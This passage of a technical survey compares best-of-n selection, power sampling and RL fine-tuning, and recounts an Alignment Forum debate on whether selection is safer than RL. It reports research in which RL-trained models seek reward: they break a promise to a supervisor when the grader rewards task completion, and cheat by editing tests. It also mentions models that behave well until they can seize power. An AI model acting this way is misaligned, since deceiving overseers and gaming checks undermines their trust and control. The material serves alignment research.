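The exchange rate is constant if β is 1 and falls as the number of samples grows if β is less than 1. With α = 2 and β = 0.6, for example, two base samples match one RL sample, but 10.6 base samples match 16 RL samples. The base model would catch up at about six samples each. The formula therefore describes the kind of crossing that Yue and colleagues observed.

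The rule also lets the base model use a different decoding method from the RL-trained model, such as a lower temperature or a tree search, which makes it easier for the base model to match RL. Sun and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5-7B models on MATH500 under 24 methods, using the same method for both models each time. The base model matched the RL-trained model under none of the methods at one, two or four samples, under two at eight samples, and under 13 at sixteen.

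For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicted the RL-trained model's pass@k with an average error of 3.4 percentage points over the four tests, compared with 6.0 points for copying the matches from MATH500 to the other tests. However, a simple prediction from the base model's greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, had an error of 3.7 points, and the difference from the rule was not statistically significant. The rule's small error is therefore weak evidence for its formula.

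The researchers then applied the rule to new cases without refitting β. For three models trained with other RL recipes, the error was between 3.3 and 4.9 points. Across seven models and four new tests, the error averaged 5.0 points, but it exceeded 8 points in five of the 28 model-test combinations and reached 13.5 in the worst one.

Sun and colleagues fitted the rule on at most 16 samples. When they extended the range to 64, and to 256 on AIME, the AIME error rose to 12.5 points, because with β = 0 the rule matches any number of RL samples to two base samples. The rule also transfers poorly between model families unless α is adjusted. When they applied the matches from Qwen2.5-7B directly to Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 10.2 points, and it fell to 3.7 after they estimated α from Llama's own MATH500 results. They present the rule as a description of one training recipe, not as a way to predict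 RL results in general.

### Power sampling

Sampling many answers is only useful with a way to choose among them. Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, needs no reward, no selector and no training. It raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)⁴.

This is an exponential tilt with β = 1/3 and the reward replaced by log π₀(y), the log-probability the base model assigns to the answer. Such a method can only "sharpen" the base model, making its likely answers more likely. If it matches RL, RL may be doing little more than sharpening.

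Power sampling sharpens the distribution over whole answers, while lowering the temperature sharpens it one token at a time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. The most likely complete answer is to plan and be right, with a probability of 38%, because guesses are split between right and wrong answers. At a temperature of 0.25, the model plans only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. With power sampling, it plans 55% of the time. The chance of a right answer rises from 71% to 74% with the low temperature and to 86% with power sampling.

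Karan and Du's algorithm repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, much like QAlign, and uses nearly nine times as much compute as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues' algorithm instead compares candidates as the model writes. At each decision, it generates eight continuations of each of the eight most likely candidates and favors candidates whose continuations are probable. In the slowest case, this reduced the time per question from 2.5 minutes to 13 seconds. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

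| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature of 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Voting among 16 answers | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Power sampling | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain over the base model, and lowering the temperature alone achieved more than half of it. Much of RL's apparent benefit here therefore comes from comparing it with a base model sampled at a poor temperature. Power sampling did better than GRPO on programming, but the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also used far more compute per question, because the GRPO model wrote one answer without looking ahead.

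Power sampling gave more varied answers than GRPO in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where 62.5% of its answers were duplicates, against 83.3% for GRPO. On a DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, power sampling added only one to three points, which is consistent with RL having already done most of the sharpening.

### What a task reward adds

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, an April 2026 reply, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie argue that rewarding correct answers does something that sharpening cannot. They trained models using the same RL procedure with two different rewards, one for correct answers and one for answers to which the base model assigned high probability.

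Sharpening without training did well on MATH500. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 58.3% with ordinary sampling, 65.8% with power sampling and 66.9% after RL on correctness. Beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers during generation, reached 69.2%. The results were different on harder problems. The table gives pass@k in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, using the best checkpoint of each RL run.

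| Method | AIME 2024, k = 1 | k = 16 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | HMMT 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 21.1 |
| Power sampling | 27.6 | 52.2 | 24.4 | 31.1 | 6.9 | 21.1 |
| RL on likelihood | 35.4 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 53.3 | 13.6 | 30.0 |
| RL on correctness | 43.4 | 64.4 | 29.0 | 48.9 | 16.6 | 26.7 |

With one sample, RL on correctness was best on all three tests. With 16 samples, RL on likelihood was better on two of them, so most of the improvement at k = 16 did not require a reward for correctness. However, choosing the RL-on-likelihood checkpoint did require known answers. With further training, RL on likelihood collapsed to 12.0% single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, while RL on correctness kept its gains.

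The collapse follows from the objective, because every additional token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so the most likely answers tend to be short. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token answer less than 0.003%. A model that optimizes likelihood well will therefore stop reasoning and answer briefly. When Mittal and colleagues trained on answers of a fixed length, the collapse largely disappeared.

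The table's poor results for power sampling are less convincing. With an exponent of 1, the power-sampling program should give the same results as ordinary sampling, but it scored only 22.4% on AIME 2024 and 16.0% on AIME 2025. An exponent of 4 improved on both figures, so the program itself probably caused some of the shortfall. The comparison between the two RL runs does not have this problem and is the better evidence that a reward for correctness adds something to sharpening.

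### Limits set by the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied mathematically how much RL can add. Their simplified language model learns only in its last layer, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. If the base model gives this answer with probability p, a form of policy gradient can raise the probability to 1 − ε using about

(1/p + 1/ε)/γ²

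reward checks, leaving out logarithms. The constant γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The term 1/p is also the average number of samples the base model needs to find the correct answer once, so both methods depend on the base model's chance of success.

When p is close to the probability of a blind guess, finding a correct answer takes impractically many tries. If an answer has 30 tokens with two options each, a blind guess is right about once in a billion tries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, RL may need exponentially many reward checks to reduce the average error much below the base model's. A process reward, which checks the answer after every token, avoids this. In the example, testing both options for each token takes at most 60 checks. In the researchers'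 simulation, when only the final answer earned a reward, the success rate stayed near zero on prompts where it had started there, but it rose with a process reward.

These theorems don't rule out RL solving problems that the base model missed in hundreds of tries. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, and RL can still learn from the rare successes. The exponential bound is also for the worst case in a very simple model. Real problems often have many correct solutions, and a small chance of finding any one of them is enough for learning to start.

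### The exchange rate for an image generator

The language-model studies mostly use a perfect selector or none. Bhatnagar used practical selectors to measure how much sampling from the base model it takes to match RL, and also had people judge the images. The RL-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained with rewards from GenEval, a program that detects objects in an image and checks their number, color and position.

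Of the 398 test prompts, 258 asked for new combinations of objects that GenEval includes, and 140 asked for objects that it doesn't include. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it, an object detector with rules similar to GenEval's and a vision-language model that answered questions about the image. The practical selector was a different vision-language model, with 8 billion parameters, that answered one yes-or-no question about whether the image matched the prompt. Bhatnagar chose this selector, the value n = 16 and the main test before generating any test images.

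| Model | One image | Best-of-16, practical selector | Best-of-16, perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| RL-trained model | 68.0% | 77.8% | not reported |

Bhatnagar's figure of 7.5 base images per RL image applies only to the perfect selector. With the practical selector, even 32 base images do not match one RL image, because going from 16 to 32 adds only 1.5 points. The base model had usually drawn a correct image, but the selector often failed to pick it. A selector suited to the task can work much better. For prompts that asked for written text, a program that reads text from images and is given the target text needed 5.6 base images to match another RL-trained model.

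People then judged the selected images in three checks. The table shows the selected base image's accuracy minus the accuracy of one RL image, in percentage points, so a negative number means RL was more accurate.

| How the base image was chosen | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical selector, 16 images, first check | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
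| Practical selector, 16 images, second check | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger selector (38 billion parameters), 16 images | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, 8 images | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| A person, 8 images | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

In these checks, RL's lead comes entirely from prompts that specify position, such as "one object left of another". The lead on those prompts holds however the image is chosen, because the base model rarely draws the right layout. RL's overall lead would grow if the test had more position prompts and disappear if it had none. The test prompts also use the same sentence patterns as the RL training prompts, which may favor RL.

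The base model appears to almost never solve some prompts. With up to 128 images per prompt, the RL-trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model missed, and the reverse was true of three. Bhatnagar then drew 1,024 images from the base model for each of the 20, and it solved ten. Eight of the remaining ten combined a position with unusual colors, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". RL thus mostly made rare successes common, as the theory would suggest, but for some prompts sampling from the base model could not replace it at any practical n.

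Generating one image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, and best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds, including selection. Bhatnagar's break-even point of about 134,000 prompts assumes 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training. This RL-trained model's developers reported using about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the break-even point to 267,000 prompts. A newer method reached a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster GPUs, which would lower the break-even point to around 36,000. On position prompts, best-of-16 would produce much worse images even where it uses less compute.

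### How the choice of judge changed the result

The automatic judges gave conflicting results on whether RL was better. On the 796 images from the first human check, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind RL when judged by people, 10.8 points behind when judged by the detector, and 0.5 points ahead when judged by the vision-language model.

The detector judge wrongly rejected more of the base model's images: it accepted 78.9% of the best-of-16 images that people considered correct, compared with 89.7% of the correct RL images. Most of the difference came from prompts about color, where the judge used the same color classifier as GenEval, which RL had trained the model to satisfy. The shared classifier was not the only cause, because the judge still accepted correct images from the two methods at different rates when it used another classifier.

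The vision-language judge accepted 95.0% of the correct images from each model, but it also accepted 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images, compared with 18.8% of the wrong RL images. The selector that chose each best-of-16 image over 15 others was also a vision-language model, so the mistakes that remained tended to be ones that such models fail to detect.

These error rates explain the whole disagreement. People accepted 70.4% of the best-of-16 images, so the vision-language judge should accept 0.704 × 95.0% + 0.296 × 34.7%, or 77%. People accepted 75.9% of the RL images, and the same calculation gives 0.759 × 95.0% + 0.241 × 18.8%, also 77%. The judge's false acceptances therefore hide the gap between the two methods. Requiring both judges to agree removed most of the false acceptances but kept the detector's bias, and put best-of-16 behind RL by 10.1 points. Bhatnagar recommends using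 a judge that differs in kind from both the reward and the selector, or having people check the selected images.

### Visual RL with up to 128 samples

Bhatnagar mainly compared many images from the base model with one from the RL model. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) generated the same number of images with both models, up to 128 per prompt. They tested four RL methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and selected images using the same score they used for evaluation. The table gives average scores out of 100 on GenEval2, a harder test of whether an image contains the requested combination of objects. The models used two settings for guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image, so each RL model is paired with the base model at the same setting.

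| Model | 1 image | 16 images | 128 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, guidance 4.5 | 18.0 | 49.8 | 68.5 |
| Flow-GRPO (public version) | 23.5 | 50.7 | 66.6 |
| GRPO-Guard | 24.0 | 48.8 | 64.4 |
| Base model, guidance 1 | 10.0 | 40.5 | 60.6 |
| DiffusionNFT | 18.3 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| AWM | 20.4 | 43.9 | 58.1 |

Every RL method improved results with one image but worsened them with 128. In a test of rendering text in images, though, the RL models stayed ahead, and their lead shrank as both approached the maximum score. When a learned reward model predicted how much people would like the images, the lead hardly changed.

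Wang and Ying explain all three results with the distribution of rewards. If ΔQ(u) is the difference between the RL and base models' rewards at quantile u, the advantage of RL with N samples is

∫ ΔQ(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes each answer's probability. All quantiles count equally with one sample, but with 128, half of the weight falls on the best 0.54% of images. On GenEval2, RL had improved typical images but made the very best ones worse, so its advantage over the base model reversed as N grew. On the preference test, RL had improved the best images almost as much as the rest. Training on an objective similar to max@k, which gives more weight to the best of several samples, kept the model slightly ahead of the base model at 128 images on GenEval2.

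The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the same vision-language model selected and scored the GenEval2 images. It was the same size and from the same family as Bhatnagar's judge, which accepted about a third of the wrong images that a similar selector had picked. Wang and Ying's base model may have gained more from such errors than the RL models did, since its images are more varied and a set of 128 is more likely to include a wrong image that the judge accepts.

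## Whether selecting outputs is safer than training on the same reward

Two methods can reach the same score and still differ in safety, because the reward model or the people behind it may be wrong, and the methods may exploit those errors differently. Researchers argued about this in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. The discussion began under a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. Buck wrote that RLHF does not seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model use its abilities helpfully. Filtering means discarding poorly rated outputs after the model writes them, as best-of-n does.

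### The dispute over correlations

A commenter, davidad, objected that people rate answers by visible signs of quality and make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In the base model's training text, those signs often accompany real quality, since passages that look well reasoned tend to be coherent and consistent with other information. davidad argued that RL can break this link because it optimizes only for the signs, while filtering preserves it by choosing among answers that the base model wrote.

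Answer length is one example, which Gao and colleagues also use. If informative answers tend to be long, the longest of 16 ordinary answers is probably informative, but a model trained to write long answers can add padding. Researchers call this failure causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty should end at the exponential tilt, which is no more prone to this failure than best-of-n. Both methods multiply an answer's base probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so among answers with the same score, the proportion that are true is the same as in the base policy. The methods differ only in how much weight they give to each score. Buck concluded that the relationship between score and true quality determines which method does worse at a given average reward, so there is no general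 reason to expect RL to be worse. Buck was not fully satisfied with this argument because it relies on the KL penalty.

The reply made davidad slightly more positive about RLHF, but davidad pointed out that a very weak penalty doesn't prevent the problem, while a very strong one stops the model from responding to feedback at all.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, broadly agreed with Buck but made an exception for reward models with huge errors. With such a model, the tilt returns a greatly overrated answer far more often than moderate selection does, as in the earlier example of mis-scored answers.

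### Two correlated variables

Erik Jenner gave a simple example of how RL could reach the same score in a worse way. Let X be the proxy score and Y the true quality of an answer. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its X averages 3.24 and its Y averages ρ times that, or 1.62 if ρ is 0.5.

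Training instead changes the distribution so that a single draw typically has a high X. The effect on Y depends on how the distribution changes.

| How the average X reaches 3.24 | Average Y | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Exponential tilt | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Raising the mean of X and nothing else | 0 | 7.00 |

The tilt raises Y as much as selection does, which supports Buck. Raising X alone gives the same score with no gain in quality, which is the outcome that worried davidad. It also takes a third more KL. In general, if training moves the average of X to s and the average of Y to y without changing their spread or correlation, then

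KL = s²/2 + (y − ρs)² / [2(1 − ρ²)].

The first term is the KL of the tilt. The second is the extra KL for departing from the natural relationship between X and Y, and it grows with the correlation. At ρ = 0.9, raising X alone takes 27.6 nats. A KL penalty therefore pushes training toward the tilt, if the optimizer can find it. Jenner was unsure what kind of change RLHF makes, and claimed only that weight updates can destroy correlations in a way that selection does not.

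Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a model that cannot reach the tilt. Part A of the network makes answers both true and persuasive, part B only true, and part C only persuasive. RL can change how much weight each part gets, but the weights must add up to 1. Suppose the weights start equal, A and B have an average strength of 1 and C of 3, and each strength has a standard deviation of 1. The base policy then averages 1.33 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. RL for persuasiveness puts all the weight on C, which raises persuasiveness to 3 and lowers truth to 0. Best-of-n needs about 3,000 samples to reach the same persuasiveness, but its answers average 1.5 for truth.

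Paul Christiano replied that with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can come only from a limit on what the model can represent. Marks thought that real networks might have this limit too, since fine-tuning may not reproduce the tilt very well. But he doubted that the example explains the overoptimization seen in experiments, because best-of-n also overoptimizes in experiments but does not in the example.

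### What the experiments say

The two methods have similar curves of gold against proxy reward, which supports Buck's position. Buck cited these curves in the discussion but did not consider them strong evidence about the long term. Buck had been bothered by the assumption of a KL penalty, but most of the RL runs behind the curves had none, so the similarity does not depend on it.

The penalized runs fit Buck's argument less well. At the same KL, they had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs but no more gold reward. A commenter on leogao's forum post about the paper pointed out that the two kinds of training must therefore have produced different policies that the gold reward model rated equally. RL can thus find more than one solution at the same distance from the base policy, as Jenner suspected. Someone replied with a guess that penalized runs need many more steps to reach a given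 KL, and that something odd happens in the extra steps.

These experiments also measure only the gap between a learned reward model and the judgments it imitates. The larger worry for davidad was the gap between a person's quick approval and what a group of researchers would conclude after unlimited time to examine the answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not capture this second gap.

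RL's larger KL at equal proxy reward supports davidad and Jenner's view, because it leaves room for RL to find a different solution. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, PPO seems to have used about six nats more than best-of-64 for summaries of similar quality. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5, six extra nats would be enough to move Y by three standard deviations in either direction. The labelers noticed no such difference, so most of the extra KL probably went into changes that did not matter to them. This is reassuring about the reward model's errors, but it can't rule out errors that the labelers shared.

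Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared the methods on safety. They asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers. The base policy was a language model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. RLHF and best-of-16 used the same reward model, but the best-of-16 system showed attackers its two highest-scoring answers instead of one. Best-of-16 was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, by the attackers' ratings. RLHF's harmlessness score from the reward model improved with size and matched that of best-of-16 at 52 billion.

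This result gives selection some support, though both methods still produced harmful answers. Ganguli and colleagues thought that best-of-16 was often harmless because it was evasive, so part of its lead may have come from being less useful. The reward model was trained on attacks against the 52-billion-parameter base policy, so it probably scored that policy's answers more reliably than those of the RLHF model. Attack ratings are also subjective. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with each other and the original attacker was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement).

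### Selection at extreme n

Jenner suspected that filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters very hard. If raters prefer simple answers because they can judge them more confidently, the most approved answers may be simple and false, and strong selection would find them. Researchers call this failure extremal Goodhart, where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds at extreme scores. Rohin Shah expected it to be worse for selection than for RL, because selection can raise the score only by picking increasingly extreme outputs.

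LawrenceC similarly argued that best-of-n would not clearly be safe if it moved as far from the base distribution as RL often does. RL often produces sentences more than 30 nats away, and reaching about 30 nats with best-of-n would take about 10¹³ samples, far more than is practical. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concludes that when the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error, strong optimization is safe if the error is light-tailed and dangerous if it is heavy-tailed.

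Best-of-n guarantees that no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, and RL has no such guarantee. This limit is useful at moderate n but offers no useful protection at n = 10¹³. If the base policy gives a disastrous answer once in a million replies, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, however wrong the reward model is. An RL-trained policy could give that answer every time at a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base policy.

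LawrenceC connected this with quantilizers, which best-of-n approximates. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs. Taylor (2015) proved that it achieves the highest expected score among policies that never raise any expected cost to more than 1/q times the base policy's. LawrenceC added that KL-penalized RL also has an optimality guarantee, but only for true rewards close enough to the proxy.

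### Behavior where no reward model is present

The argument so far covers only answers to prompts that the reward model scores. Training also changes how the model behaves in other situations, while best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. For example, training could lead to reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it has learned about its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rather than on what its developers or users want.

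Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. In their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers define

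grader gap = rate of behavior f when the grader wants f and the other party does not − rate of f when the preferences are reversed.

Setting two parties against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

The first behaviors were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap rose during RL, whether the other party was the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

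In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

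So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on which behavior it had learned the grader would reward. A test that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style feature, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

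These results are good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but not that it usually does. The o3 results come from one run and mostly short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may have had unintended effects, although the researchers considered several other explanations for the rise and found none adequate. Without the documents, two o3 checkpoints acted on cues about the grader at similar rates, in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues trust this measure less because a model may recognize the cues as a test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks, so a small grader gap would not prove a model safe.

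The study had no best-of-n arm, so it can't show that selection would have produced safer answers under the same grader. Selection can also produce bad answers if the grader is bad. Suppose a model breaks the promise in 40% of its answers, and only those answers complete the task. Best-of-8 with a selector that rewards completion would return a broken promise 98% of the time. But selection doesn't change the model, so the rate would return to 40% or less if the developer corrected the selector or switched it off. A tendency learned through RL would stay in the weights even after the developer corrected the grader.

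Selecting outputs without training leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training on the selected outputs changes them and can teach the model to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained such a model to test their method. They told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept only the runs in which it did so, removed the instruction from the model's written reasoning, and trained the model on the result. When the documents set the grader against users, this model had a grader gap of 81 points on short Python tasks. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not include such an instruction, so it may be much less likely to have this effect.

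### The limits of selection as a safeguard

Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, which is also a weakness, because anyone with a copy of them can skip the selector and sample from the base policy. If RL has made harmful answers rarer, every copy of the trained weights keeps that improvement, which may extend to prompts that no reward model ever scores.

Selection also fails when the base policy rarely behaves as wanted. If only one in 1,000 answers is safe under an attack, best-of-16 has a 1.6% chance of sampling a safe one, while RL can make safe answers common if enough of them are sampled during training.

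Buck gave another reason why training might be safer, in a comparison of RLHF with prompting. If RLHF gets better performance from a model than prompting does, developers can reach a given level of performance with a less capable model, which is less able to cause a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to RL compared with best-of-n when developers lack the compute for many samples. In WebGPT, RL improved the largest model's score about as much as a thirteenfold increase in size would have. The argument assumes that RLHF brings out dangerous abilities less effectively than useful ones, and davidad, who reconstructed it step by step, was skeptical of several of its premises.

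Neither method solves the two problems Buck considered most serious for RLHF with unaided human judges. People may be unable to tell whether an answer is good, and a model may behave well only until it has an opportunity to seize power. JanB, another commenter, noted that the second problem can arise in any RL scheme that rewards or penalizes only a model's outputs. Best-of-n selection is also based only on outputs, so if the base policy had this problem, all n candidates could look equally good to the selector.
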